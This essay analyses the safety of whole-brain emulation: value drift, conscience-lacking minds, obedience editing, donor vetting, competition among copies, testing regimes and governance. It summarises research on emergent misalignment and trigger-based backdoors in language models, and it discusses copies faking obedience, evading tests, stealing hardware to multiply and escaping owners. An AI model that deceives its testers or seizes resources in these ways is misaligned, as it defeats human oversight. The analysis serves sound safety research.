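Some donors might also have reason to worry. Many human values are indexical, meaning they refer to the person who holds them. If a donor's strongest wish is "I want to be rich", a perfect copy will want itself to be rich, not the donor. The two would have identical values and be rivals for the same money. An accurate copy of an unselfish person would have less reason to compete with its original. Supporters accept that a copy's loyalty might weaken over time, because the two would have different experiences and the copy would have to keep studying the original to know what the original wanted.

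Objectors also worry that if an emulation eventually controlled the resources of whole stars, a moral mistake that does limited damage in one lifetime could cause suffering on an enormous scale. They think it is risky to base a safety plan on the assumption that people's values are whatever they would settle on after reflection, because philosophers have long disagreed about such questions.

Supporters reply that the plan only has to prevent extinction. Once the immediate danger had passed, emulations would have plenty of time to work out their values, and only some of them would need to succeed. The first people emulated could be unusually good at philosophy. But such people are not typical of humanity. They are probably more likely to be atheists, for example, and many religious people might object to giving them so much influence. The first emulations would also have to choose to share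 their power by letting others join them, and good reasoning about ethics doesn't guarantee that they would.

### Partly corrupted values

An enhanced emulation might keep some of its human values and lose others. The result could be much worse than the best possible future but much better than extinction. People who worry about de novo AI often expect a more extreme outcome, either a future that is about as good as possible if the AI's developers give it the right goals, or human extinction if they don't.

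How much people would lose depends partly on whether the emulation's goals have diminishing returns. Suppose it divides a fixed amount of resources between other people's welfare and a private project. It gives people's welfare a weight of *w* and the project a weight of 1 − *w*, and *x* is the share that goes to people. If each extra unit of resources brings less benefit than the one before, the emulation might choose *x* to maximise

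w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(1 − x)

The best choice is x = w. If drift reduced *w* from 0.5 to 0.4, people would get 40% of the resources instead of half, which could still be a vast amount. Without diminishing returns, the emulation would maximise

w x + (1 − w)(1 − x)

and give everything to the goal with the larger weight. People would get everything if *w* were 0.51 and nothing if it were 0.49. Many human wishes do have diminishing returns, since a second house usually matters less than the first, and this makes an intermediate outcome more plausible. If the emulation loses a value completely, though, *w* is zero and people get nothing in either case.

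Some goals also directly conflict. A mind can satisfy its love of both music and mathematics, but it can't satisfy both compassion and cruelty toward the same person. If enhancement weakened compassion and left cruelty or the desire for power intact, the result could be worse than extinction. An AI with no interest in people would have little reason to keep them alive and make them suffer, but a human mind without compassion might still want others around to admire it, obey it or take the blame.

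Supporters of an evolutionary search think that outcomes worse than extinction are only slightly more likely with an emulation than with de novo AI. Others think they are much more likely, because a search that selects only for intelligence could easily remove compassion and leave the desire for company and control. No data exist to settle this, but even a small probability could matter a great deal. Suppose the best future is worth 1 and extinction 0, and de novo AI has an even chance of each, for an expected value of 0.5. Suppose an enhanced emulation has a 30% chance of the best future, a 50% chance of one worth half as much, a 15% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of something worse. If the worst outcome is as far below extinction as the best is above it, the expected value is

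0.30 + 0.25 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.5

and the emulation's advantage disappears.

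## How emulation could produce capable minds without a conscience

An emulation could lack a conscience even if nobody tried to make it smarter. It could be selectively amoral, meaning that its intelligence is intact but its moral motivation is missing, either altogether or toward certain people or acts. It might feel nothing for anyone, or it might be devoted to its owner but feel nothing for the people its owner wants to harm. Evidence from brain damage and psychopathy suggests that such minds are possible, though many crude ways of producing them would also impair their judgement.

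Modellers might create a capable emulation without a conscience by accident, by leaving out the parts of the brain that make people care about each other. An owner might create one on purpose. The person whose brain was scanned might have had little conscience. Or a population of copies might start with ordinary consciences and gradually lose them, because the copies with fewer scruples earn more and multiply faster.

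### Leaving out the deeper brain

The parts of the brain that matter most for morality may be the hardest to copy. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. It starts life knowing almost nothing and builds knowledge and skills from experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits come from evolution. They produce hunger, pain and the pleasure of company, and send the reward signals that shape what the rest of the brain learns.

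To oversimplify, a squirrel and a person may learn in much the same way, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a person's rewards gaining status. In Byrnes's account, sympathy, guilt and the sense of fairness also depend on inborn drives in the steering subsystem. A mind with a cortex but without those drives could learn which acts people call unfair, but it would have no reason to care about unfairness.

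A modelling team would probably get the cortex working first, because it is fairly uniform and because testing whether a model can solve problems is easier than testing whether it gets angry at the right times. The team would then add whatever else the model needed to be useful, and might stop there. The resulting model could reason and plan well but lack the circuits behind sympathy and guilt.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) gives some idea of how much harder the steering subsystem would be to copy. It reviews atlases of the mouse brain that classify neurons by which genes are active in them. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but they mostly repeat the same few types. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain far more types, most of them rare. If a type has only a few thousand neurons, conventional counting methods could easily miss a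 30% loss, which would be only several hundred to a thousand or so neurons.

If a group of 5,000 neurons in a human brain were essential for guilt, it would make up one in every 17 million of the brain's neurons. A model could leave it out and still include more than 99.9999% of the neurons, so an overall accuracy score would not reveal the omission.

Small groups of brain cells can strongly affect feelings. Chen and Macosko cite experiments on rodents in which stimulating particular groups caused thirst, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation. They also cite case studies of patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases are few, and they don't show that the same cells produce those feelings in everyday life.

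Chen and Macosko took the idea of the two subsystems from Byrnes and thank him for help with the writing, so their paper is not independent support for that idea. The atlases are independent evidence about where the cell types are, but they don't show which types a conscience needs.

The theory also has to explain why damage to the prefrontal cortex, which belongs to the learning subsystem, can weaken guilt. The steering circuits may be unable to recognise an abstract concept such as a broken promise, so the cortex would have to learn it and signal to them when it applies. Damage to the cortex could then interrupt that signal even if the inborn drives were intact. If so, modellers would have to copy the connections between the two subsystems accurately, as well as the subsystems themselves.

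The weakest assumption in this route is that a copy with so much missing would still be capable. The brainstem controls waking and sleeping, and a mind without drives might not do anything. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected that models with errors in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Leaving out parts of the brain therefore produces a capable amoral mind only if the team restores the drives needed for work but not the social ones.

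Nobody has shown that emulation can produce a capable mind without a conscience, but commercial testing would make that outcome more likely. A copy with no curiosity might do no work at all, which its developers would notice within hours, but they might not notice missing guilt because the copy could still do its work perfectly well.

A copied adult would also have decades of learned habits. People who have found it useful to ask questions may keep asking them even without an inborn urge to explore, and the same could be true of keeping promises. Habits like these could make the copy seem decent at first. But it would go on learning, and if lying no longer felt bad, it might gradually start to lie whenever lying was useful.

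Teaching the copy to behave better might not help. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite research in which therapy for psychopaths failed and may have made them more dangerous by improving the social skills they used to manipulate people. They also cite a more optimistic review, so it is unsettled whether therapy helps human patients. For an emulation, it would be better to find the missing circuit and add it.

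### Editing for obedience

An emulation's owner could have strong reasons to weaken its conscience. An emulated engineer with a conscience might report a crime, object when the company deletes copies of a colleague, or refuse to build a weapon. A government might want police who never hesitate. Shulman points out that a state could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one mind, and could even assign one copy to watch each of its other residents. These copies could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a permanent dictatorship, depending on what they were loyal to.

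Hanson suspected that human values already varied enough for many employers to find the workers they wanted without editing emulations. He also considered cruder methods, such as simulated drugs or torture, which an owner could try repeatedly from the same starting point. He did not advocate them, but thought that if they worked, "someone somewhere would likely use them".

Obedience is also much cheaper to test than intelligence. By the earlier estimate, testing whether a change has made an emulation better at research could cost $29 million per copy. Testing whether it will follow an order that its donor would have refused might take only half an hour, which would cost $20,000, about 1,400 times less. A copy could pretend to be obedient, so a careful owner would need more than one test, but the total would still be far lower.

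The history of attempts to control people is somewhat reassuring, but it is a poor guide to what an owner could do to an emulation. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that cult "brainwashing" generally doesn't work, that most members eventually leave, and that even ruthless dictatorships meet widespread resistance when they try to remake people's values. However, cult members can walk away, and dictators could not edit their subjects or restart them from a saved state.

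Hanson's reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), makes a different objection. It argues that genes and culture have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, so pushing loyalty much further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. This is convincing for total devotion but less so for selective amorality, because people have often been loyal to their own side and cruel to outsiders. An owner who wanted that combination would be strengthening a tendency that many donors already have.

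Deliberate editing is most likely to go wrong by changing more than its target. An owner might remove an emulation's reluctance to deceive competitors and find that it now deceives the owner too.

Narrow changes to language models can spread in just this way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave none. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that the apparent intention mattered more than the code. A model trained to write insecure code only after a particular trigger gave harmful answers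 mostly when the trigger was present. In later experiments with bad medical advice, Turner, Soligo and colleagues could confine the bad behaviour to medicine by penalising changes elsewhere, though the models learned general bad behaviour more easily. These results come only from artificial networks, and nobody knows whether an edit to an emulated brain would spread similarly.

If edits to brains spread, owners who wanted a ruthless but loyal emulation would have a selfish reason to be careful, because an edit that made it ruthless could also make it disloyal. That protects other people only until somebody learns to confine the edit. The experiments with the trigger and the penalty suggest that confining it may be possible, at least in artificial networks.

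### Who volunteers

An accurate copy of someone with little conscience would also have little conscience. Everyone from the scanning technicians to the modellers could do their job well and still produce a dangerous mind, so it matters who would want to be a donor.

The best data come from *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 1,007 English-speaking adults online. Participants filled in personality questionnaires, judged 12 moral dilemmas and read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one, then copy his brain onto a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated whether he had acted rightly.

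| Trait | Correlation with approval of the scientist |
|---|---|
| Willingness to harm one person to save several | 0.26 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 |
| Sensitivity to sexual disgust | −0.32 |

Machiavellianism is a calculating and manipulative attitude to other people. One questionnaire statement was "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". Its correlation of 0.18 with approval means the trait accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Squeamishness about sex predicted people's answers considerably better.

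Laakasuo and colleagues predicted that psychopathy would correlate with approval. The link was weak and disappeared when they adjusted their statistical model, so they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, which fitted the data better. They describe the result as pre-registered in the abstract but call the analysis exploratory in the main text, so the finding needs replication. The survey also measured moral approval of a fictional scientist, and people may approve of someone else's choice without wanting to make it themselves.

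Even a weak correlation can matter if only the keenest people volunteer. Suppose willingness to be scanned has the same correlation of 0.18 with Machiavellianism, both follow a bell curve, and the keenest 1% of people volunteer. On average they are 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in willingness, so their average Machiavellianism is

0.18 × 2.67 ≈ 0.48

standard deviations above the mean. The typical volunteer would be more manipulative than about 68% of people, which is hardly alarming. But the proportion who were extremely manipulative, at least two standard deviations above the mean, would rise from 2.3% to about 6%. A project that chose donors at random from its volunteers would therefore run a noticeably higher risk of copying someone dangerous.

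Early donors and people who experiment on their own copies may be unusually willing to take risks, and this may distinguish them from other people more than manipulativeness does. But someone with weeks to live gives up much less by agreeing to a fatal scan, so their consent is weaker evidence about their character. Hanson thought that many early emulations might be copies of cryonics patients, people whose bodies were frozen after death in the hope of later revival, if permission to experiment on their brains was easier to get. Many people who worry about AI safety are also interested in emulation, so the volunteers might include some unusually cautious people.

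The weakest point in this route is the selection of donors. A project needs very few donors and could reject almost every volunteer, so the outcome depends on the traits it selects for. Hanson expected investors to favour capable people with "extreme and pliable values", because their copies would be the most likely to repay a loan. In a 2016 Econlib article, a critic of Hanson's later book wondered why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people.

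Choosing one bad donor could do a great deal of harm. Hanson thought that if scanning was expensive and copying cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen donors might fill almost every kind of job.

### Competition among copies

Competition could change the values of a population of emulations even if every donor was decent and nobody edited anything. Hanson's argument begins with an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, even if the copy would have to borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Each new copy lowers the fees that lawyers can charge. If nobody stops the copying, fees fall to the lowest level that any such lawyer will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers may then be copies of one person.

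Copies inherit values far more exactly than children do, so values that lead to more copies spread quickly. Hanson expected most emulations to end up valuing life even when it was hard or short. He thought they would see deletion as little worse than forgetting a drunken party, and would give up pleasures that didn't make them more productive.

Sotala and Yampolskiy relay a similar worry from Bostrom. Humour, love, literature, raising children and much else that gives life meaning helped our ancestors survive but might not help an emulation compete. Bostrom also imagined people handing over so many of their skills to unconscious software that they no longer experienced anything.

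A worker could lose these pleasures and keep a conscience, since someone who never jokes can still be honest. Competition removes scruples only if they cost money. Suppose two groups of copies start out equal in number, but one turns down dishonest work and so can afford 5% fewer new copies than the other in each round of copying. The honest group would make up about 7% of the population after 50 rounds and about 0.6% after 100, even though no individual copy had become less honest.

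Theft could have the same effect. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe emulations that break into other people's hardware, replace the mind running there with a copy of themselves, and perhaps impersonate the victim. Emulations willing to do this would multiply at the expense of those that were not, unless computer security was very good.

Shulman uses the term "superorganisms" for groups of copies so committed to a shared aim that each member would accept deletion to serve it. Members would not resist the practice, described earlier, of restarting a rested copy and deleting it after work. Shulman thinks that doing this for every task of less than an hour or so could raise output on such tasks severalfold. Emulations that feared death would try to escape, so groups that accepted deletion would have an advantage.

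Suitable donors may already exist. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives.

Members of a superorganism could be extremely selfless toward each other. But competition would reward concern for outsiders only when it helped the group, so they could become another kind of selectively amoral mind. Shulman gives the example of two powers, each of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would certainly lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. Ordinary people would have a very good reason not to attack. But a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies, so the retaliation would be no worse for its members than everyday deletion.

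Fierce competition might also push emulations to make dangerous changes to their minds. If a change raised productivity but sometimes caused insanity or altered values, emulations that refused it might no longer earn enough to pay for their hardware. Shulman warns that this could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

### Whether a conscience would pay

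The example of the two groups works just as well in reverse. If customers trusted the honest group more, and it could afford 5% more copies each round, the dishonest group would dwindle instead. The weakest part of the argument from competition is therefore its assumption that scruples lose a group more money than they bring in.

Large families of copies would have good reasons to be honest. Hanson thought that a large group of standardised workers might be especially good at building a reputation. But because the copies are so alike, customers who caught one cheating would have a reason to distrust the rest. If each copy had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious scandal each year, a single worker could probably ignore the risk, but a family of 10,000 copies would have a 63% chance of a scandal each year. Hanson also suggested that lenders might refuse to lend to anyone whose copy had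 deliberately defaulted, and that the law could hold all copies responsible for the crimes of one.

In his reply to Shulman, Hanson argued that copies could get most of the benefits of superorganisms through contracts, property rights and trade. Before being copied, a mind could agree that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Such contracts would still favour people who accept them peacefully, but those people would not need to be devoted to a group. Hanson added that shared values have always been easier to maintain in a team or a firm than in a nation.

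Cooperation may depend on conscience as well. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that a group of copies would gain little from sharing values if they were all psychopaths. Another argued that superorganisms loyal only to themselves could not form a stable society. Copies with no concern for anyone would have to guard against one another, using time and money that decent copies could put into their work.

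These replies are stronger against complete amorality than against selective amorality. A company that hires an emulated negotiator wants one that will never cheat the company, but may not mind if it misleads the other side. Customers could reward emulations for being trustworthy toward whoever pays them and indifferent to everyone else. Competition would favour wider decency only if people outside the deal could find out what had happened and punish it, for example by suing or refusing to do business.

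Competition on this scale also needs a large population of copies. At the earlier hardware estimate, all the world's AI chips could run only about 2,000 emulations, far too few to push wages down to the cost of staying alive. Hardware would have to become much cheaper before competition changed the values of a whole population, but a missing circuit or a badly chosen donor could affect even the first emulation.

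## Choosing, testing and governing emulated people

There would probably be few human emulations at first, because each would need thousands of chips. A project could therefore choose carefully whom to copy, how to test the copy and what changes to allow. Shulman also asked whether emulations that nobody yet trusts could help produce trustworthy ones.

### Choosing a donor by track record

A manipulative candidate can lie on a personality questionnaire, but a long record of behaviour is harder to fake. Selectors could look for times when the candidate could have cheated without getting caught but didn't, or gave up power when the rules required it. They could also interview former employees, whom the candidate had little reason to charm.

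Vetting can be strict, even if that means rejecting many good candidates by mistake. In an earlier hypothetical example, about 6% of the keenest volunteers were extremely manipulative. Suppose vetting catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 10% of everyone else. The share of extremely manipulative people among those who pass is then

0.06 × 0.1 ÷ (0.06 × 0.1 + 0.94 × 0.9) ≈ 0.7%.

If such people are good at fooling selectors and vetting catches only half of them, the share is 3.4%.

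Vetting donors does nothing if the dangerous person runs the project, because someone who owned the scanners could choose to be the donor. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) reports that Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worried that people with dangerous personality traits could gain power through emulation.

Even a donor's excellent record is weaker evidence about how an emulation would behave as one of 50 copies or with the power to redesign its own mind, because no human has ever been in either situation. Choosing several donors with different backgrounds would reduce the risk that every emulation had the same hidden flaw.

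### Testing a copy before changing it

The donor's record is useful only if the copy is faithful, so a project could forbid enhancing the copy until it passes fidelity tests. Otherwise, if an enhanced copy turns out to feel no guilt, its operators can't easily tell whether the scan, the model or the enhancement caused this.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a large set of tests, from spike timing to planning, language and social understanding. The copy has to match the donor rather than score well, so a dyslexic donor should have a dyslexic copy. They also suggest a legal minimum for fidelity, because companies could otherwise sell cheap emulations that left their customers mentally impaired.

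Researchers have not agreed on which tests to use or what counts as a pass, and Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient. They suggest testing the copy straight after the upload, before its new circumstances change its personality. Testing this early is a good way to find errors in the scan, but it would miss errors in the plasticity rules whose effects appear slowly.

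They also want modellers to use the tests when deciding how much detail to include. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the tests less useful as a safety check, just as an exam is less informative if the pupil has practised on the same questions. An independent body could keep some tests secret, particularly those of guilt and concern for others. Many standard tests measure other things, such as navigating a maze or naming the colour of printed words, and a copy could match its donor on all of those without having a conscience.

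### Unaltered copies as judges

After each small enhancement, unaltered copies of the donor could spend some weeks with the enhanced copy and decide whether they still trusted it. If they didn't, the operators would restore the previous version. The unaltered copies would know the donor's private standards better than any outsider.

Judges copied from the same donor would share that donor's weaknesses. If the donor was easily flattered, ten copies could all fall for the same flattery, and their ten votes would be worth little more than one. Adding judges copied from other donors would help. A judge that ran for years would change, and restarting it from a saved state would undo the changes but make it forget the earlier rounds.

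Careful judging takes time and money. If each round needs a month of testing and two months of judging, five judges at $40,000 an hour each would cost about $290 million a round. The 17 rounds in an earlier example would take more than four years, while a rival that skipped the judges would finish in 17 months. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that groups of emulations that fear each other may have a reason to attack first. A rival's growing lead could give them that reason. Slow enhancement therefore depends on agreement among everyone able to enhance an emulation, or on somebody with the power to enforce it.

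### Limits on copying and editing

A billionaire who wants to run a large organisation has to find and manage people with their own aims. An emulation could instead spend its money on copies of itself. Eckersley argued that a thousandfold increase in its resources could therefore bring a thousandfold increase in what it could do. The gain may be smaller because copies can disagree, but the possibility is a good reason to limit how many copies of one donor may run at once.

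Such a limit would be easiest to enforce while emulations need a lot of hardware. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would use up to 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If better hardware could do the same work with 100 chips that each used as much electricity, they would use up to 70 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary office building.

A ban on all editing would stop owners from removing an emulation's conscience, but it would also stop doctors from adding a circuit that the modellers had left out. Licensing each edit would allow the repair. Inspectors could not enforce the licences just by comparing a running emulation with a saved version, because learning constantly changes its synapses. They would need a secure record of every change that did not come from the emulation's plasticity rules.

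### Rights and ordinary incentives

Most people obey the law partly because they have something to lose. An emulation with wages, property and access to a court would have something to lose too, whereas one whose owner could delete it at any time would have a reason to escape. Giving emulations rights could therefore protect humans as well, unless the emulations were so capable that they no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

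Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, suggests that emulations should have legal protection or own the hardware they run on, since it is "in a sense their physical bodies". Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, objects that the people enforcing this protection would be no more reliable than the people it was meant to restrain. He has the same doubt about licensing the creators of emulations or having research ethics boards oversee their work. There is little solid evidence that such boards protect human subjects, and several studies found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing.

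Chomanski prefers competition. Emulations could pay rival companies to protect them, or choose which country to belong to and pay taxes there. A company that neglected its clients would lose them to another.

This works only for emulations that can leave and have money to spend. Somebody would first have to make the owner release the emulation. Linssen and Koene also warn that an emulation designed for a particular company's hardware might be hard to move. If competition pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, an emulation would have nothing left to pay for protection. Chomanski acknowledges that countries might also compete for research by weakening their definitions of abuse.

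Some proposed rights for emulated people would make safeguards harder to apply. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists several, including the rights to copy oneself and to have full access to one's own source code. An emulation with both could multiply and enhance itself without anyone's permission. The list also includes a right not to be experimented on, which would rule out much of the testing described above unless the emulation agreed.

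Copying people would also complicate voting. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg asks what would stop people from using cheap copies to stuff ballot boxes. If every copy had a vote, someone could win an election by buying enough chips to run the copies. But if all the copies of one donor shared a vote, that would include people who had lived separate lives for decades.

### Stolen copies and open research

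All these safeguards depend on an emulation staying where its operators put it. Someone who stole a copy could ignore the limits on editing, skip the judges and force the copy to work. Theft of computing power is also a risk, because it would let emulations multiply.

If each copy could seize enough hardware every month to run one more, a single emulation would become 2,048 copies in 11 months. That is roughly as many as all the world's AI chips could run, by the earlier estimate. Renting the hardware to run them would cost about $700 billion a year. If theft is easy, power goes to whoever is best at breaking into computers, and everyone else has a reason to attack first.

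Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger depends largely on computer security. They conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing power, but more likely to destabilise international politics if computing power is easy to steal. They also conclude that publishing emulation research and software makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable".

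An open research project could release its software and keep its donors' brain files secret, much as people use public encryption software with private keys. Many groups could then check the models for errors, and no single group would control the technology. But anyone who stole a brain file would already have the software to run it.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness because they see some reasons to think computers can be made secure. Linssen and Koene, however, think full security may never be possible, with attackers and defenders each improving in response to the other. They imagine criminals torturing an emulation until somebody pays a ransom. Eckersley and Sandberg made their case before AI could find software flaws on its own, an ability that helps both attackers and defenders.

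The 2016 proposal for an evolutionary search instead favours heavy regulation or a monopoly, because it requires everyone who can alter emulations to go slowly or stop early. One careless group could spoil the plan. A monopoly would reduce the risk of accidents, but it would be disastrous if the monopolist was malicious. Chomanski opposes monopoly because emulations would have nowhere to go if their owner mistreated them.

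One compromise is to publish the methods for making and testing faithful copies, but require a licence to enhance the copies. That would let outsiders check the science without encouraging everyone to run an evolutionary search. It would still depend on keeping the copies secure, because anyone who can run a copy can also alter it at random and test the result.

Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would still be slower, making its effects more gradual. They suggest, with less confidence, scanning brains before anyone fully understands them, so that more emulations exist at the start and it is harder for copies of a few people to dominate.

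### When a safety measure wrongs the emulation

If an emulation is a person, some measures that make it safer could seriously wrong it. Sandberg approaches this problem through animals and proposes a principle of analogy for how to treat virtual ones. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse shows the same cruelty. He told Live Science that researchers should assume an emulated animal may be as conscious as the real one, and that they could give it virtual painkillers or leave out its pain systems.

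Leaving out pain would make the copy less faithful. It might also damage the copy's sympathy and guilt, which in Byrnes's account come from the same steering subsystem as pain.

The difficulties with human emulations start at the scan, which Sandberg compares to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, and he thinks their makers would have a duty to look after them. He considers deleting an emulation less bad if a recent backup exists, because the emulation loses only the memories it formed after the backup.

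That helps to justify restoring an unaltered copy after an hour's test, but not deleting the failures of an evolutionary search, because each failure is an altered mind with no other version. The operators could pause them instead. Storing 1,000 failures would cost about $70 million a month, a small fraction of the cost of testing them, but the bill would grow with every round and nobody would know when it was right to stop paying.

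Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that making an AI safe conflicts with treating it well. They imagine Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers. A company repeatedly tests her, erases her memories and adjusts her mind until she has the goals it wants. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this could wrong her: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. The safeguards described above carry several of these risks.

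| Safeguard | Possible wrong | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the emulation doesn't know about | Deception and surveillance | The donor agrees beforehand, and testers explain afterwards |
| Restoring an earlier version | Destruction | Pausing the later version instead of deleting it |
| Editing its values | Brainwashing | Asking an unaltered copy for permission |
| Holding back enhancement | Stunting | Regular review by an independent body |
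| Using copies as judges | Exploitation | Wages and a right to stop |

Bradley and Saad consider several replies. The company might say it could give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. They answer that benefiting someone doesn't undo a wrong done to them, and that pleasure given to one copy can't compensate another. The company might also say that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse. They point out that if every company reasoned this way, the companies would together create the race they feared.

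The philosopher Steve Petersen replies more radically that it can be permissible to create artificial people who want above all to serve. Bradley and Saad answer that nobody could give Emma such wishes from the start, so the company would have to shape them through the very process that needs justifying. Her consent after that process would come too late to justify it, and could hardly be informed if the tests depended on deceiving her.

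A faithful copy of one donor is easier to justify than Emma, because the donor could agree before the scan to secret tests, pauses and some loss of memory. It would also involve far less harm, at least at first. One stage of Emma's training involves about 10 million years of experience, which would take all the world's AI chips about 1,000 years to run, even if every emulation ran at five times real time.

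The donor's consent would not be enough, though, because the copy would have to live through the tests. A volunteer in a medical trial can withdraw at any time, but if a copy withdrew from a safety test, the testers would have to decide whether to respect its wishes just when they had most reason to examine it.

The problem also remains if we doubt that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's, and that even a 1% chance would be enough to require a justification. If the chance is 1% and deleting a person is as bad as killing one, deleting 1,000 altered copies would be as bad in expectation as killing ten people.

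Their most direct remedy is a global moratorium on more advanced AI and emulations until people have a plan for making these systems safe and treating them well. They also suggest four milder policies: banning particular designs, funding research on AI consciousness and safety, taxing the creation or mistreatment of systems that might be conscious, and giving such systems legal protection.

The tax could backfire with emulations. It would be highest for the copies that showed the most signs of feeling, so developers could save money by leaving feelings out. Some developers might then produce a capable mind without a conscience, which the other safeguards are meant to prevent. Taxing only mistreatment would avoid most of this problem.

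### What existing law covers

Existing laws on bodies, data and AI would cover parts of an emulation project, though they were written for other purposes. In the United States, adults can leave their bodies to research under state versions of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act. This would probably let a laboratory scan a dead donor's brain, but it would not let technicians pump in the fixative while the donor was alive. American assisted-dying laws require patients to take the lethal drug themselves, so the technicians would have to wait until the patient died, and the brain begins to deteriorate within minutes of death.

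Several places have laws that protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information obtained from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-recording headsets, to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, but both define it as information from measuring the nervous system's activity. A scan of a dead brain records its structure, so it might not qualify as neural data. The European Union's main privacy law does not cover the dead, although member states can add their own rules. A short headset recording may therefore have better protection than a complete scan of the same person's brain after death.

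Ownership of the scan is also uncertain. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court ruled that a patient did not own the cells his doctors had removed and turned into a commercial product, though he could sue them for failing to get his informed consent. A court that followed this reasoning might let a company own a donor's scan. A contract could give the donor's family some control, but Sandberg asks in Live Science whether a contract would bind every copy of the person who signed it.

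An emulation would probably start out as property. IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded* describes a common view among lawyers that an emulation is not a person because it has no human body and no biological parents. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, and a court would have to decide whether "artificial intelligence" included a copied human. Without legal personhood, an emulation could not sue a company that broke a promise to pay it or to leave its mind alone. The company could set up a trust and appoint someone to enforce the promise, as American states already allow for pets.

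## How partial emulations could feed into other AI

An emulation project would have working models of parts of a brain, such as a patch of cortex or the learning rule of one kind of neuron, long before it could copy a whole person. Most safeguards for emulated people apply only once a whole person has been copied. AI companies could build the partial models into their own systems, which would then gain some of the brain's abilities without anyone's values. Some people therefore think emulation research does more harm than good, even though they would welcome a finished emulation.

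### Bostrom's warning

In The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom predicted that efforts to emulate a brain would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude copy of a person. He disliked this because developers could build brain-derived AI without fully understanding it, much as a pupil can pass an exam by copying a classmate. He preferred AI that programmers had worked out from first principles, because they might be able to prove theorems about how it would behave.

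His book *Superintelligence* makes a similar prediction. The reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote him as expecting AI to arrive before emulation, even if emulation research went quickly, because of "neuromorphic AIs based on partial emulations". In a passage reproduced in *brain emulation*, he adds that successful emulation would not end the danger, because the world would still face a second transition, to more powerful AI that was not a copy of anyone.

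Part of Bostrom's comparison is out of date. Companies built today's leading AI models by training very large networks on huge amounts of data, rather than by working out a design from first principles. That is closer to a path he called brute force, which he also disliked because developers wouldn't understand what they had built. Brain-derived AI might still be more dangerous than a language model, but developers lack that understanding in both cases.

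### Why useful parts would come first

The fullest version of the argument against emulation research dates from 2026. It has five steps.

1. A human emulation needs many different parts, including models of many types of cell, the wiring between them, their chemical signals and the rules by which they learn.
2. Some of these parts are much harder to copy than others.
3. Researchers will therefore have some working parts for years before they have all of them.
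4. What they learn will reach AI companies, which have the money, computers and engineers to use it.
5. Emulation research therefore does harm until it is almost finished, and does good only if somebody finishes it.

The second step has plenty of support. Signals that last milliseconds are easier to model than changes that take days, and the repetitive cortex is easier to model than the varied circuits beneath it. The third step would fail only if nearly all the data arrived at once, for example from a scanner that took up 95% of the project and produced nothing until it was complete. But researchers already have maps and models of small brains and of pieces of larger ones.

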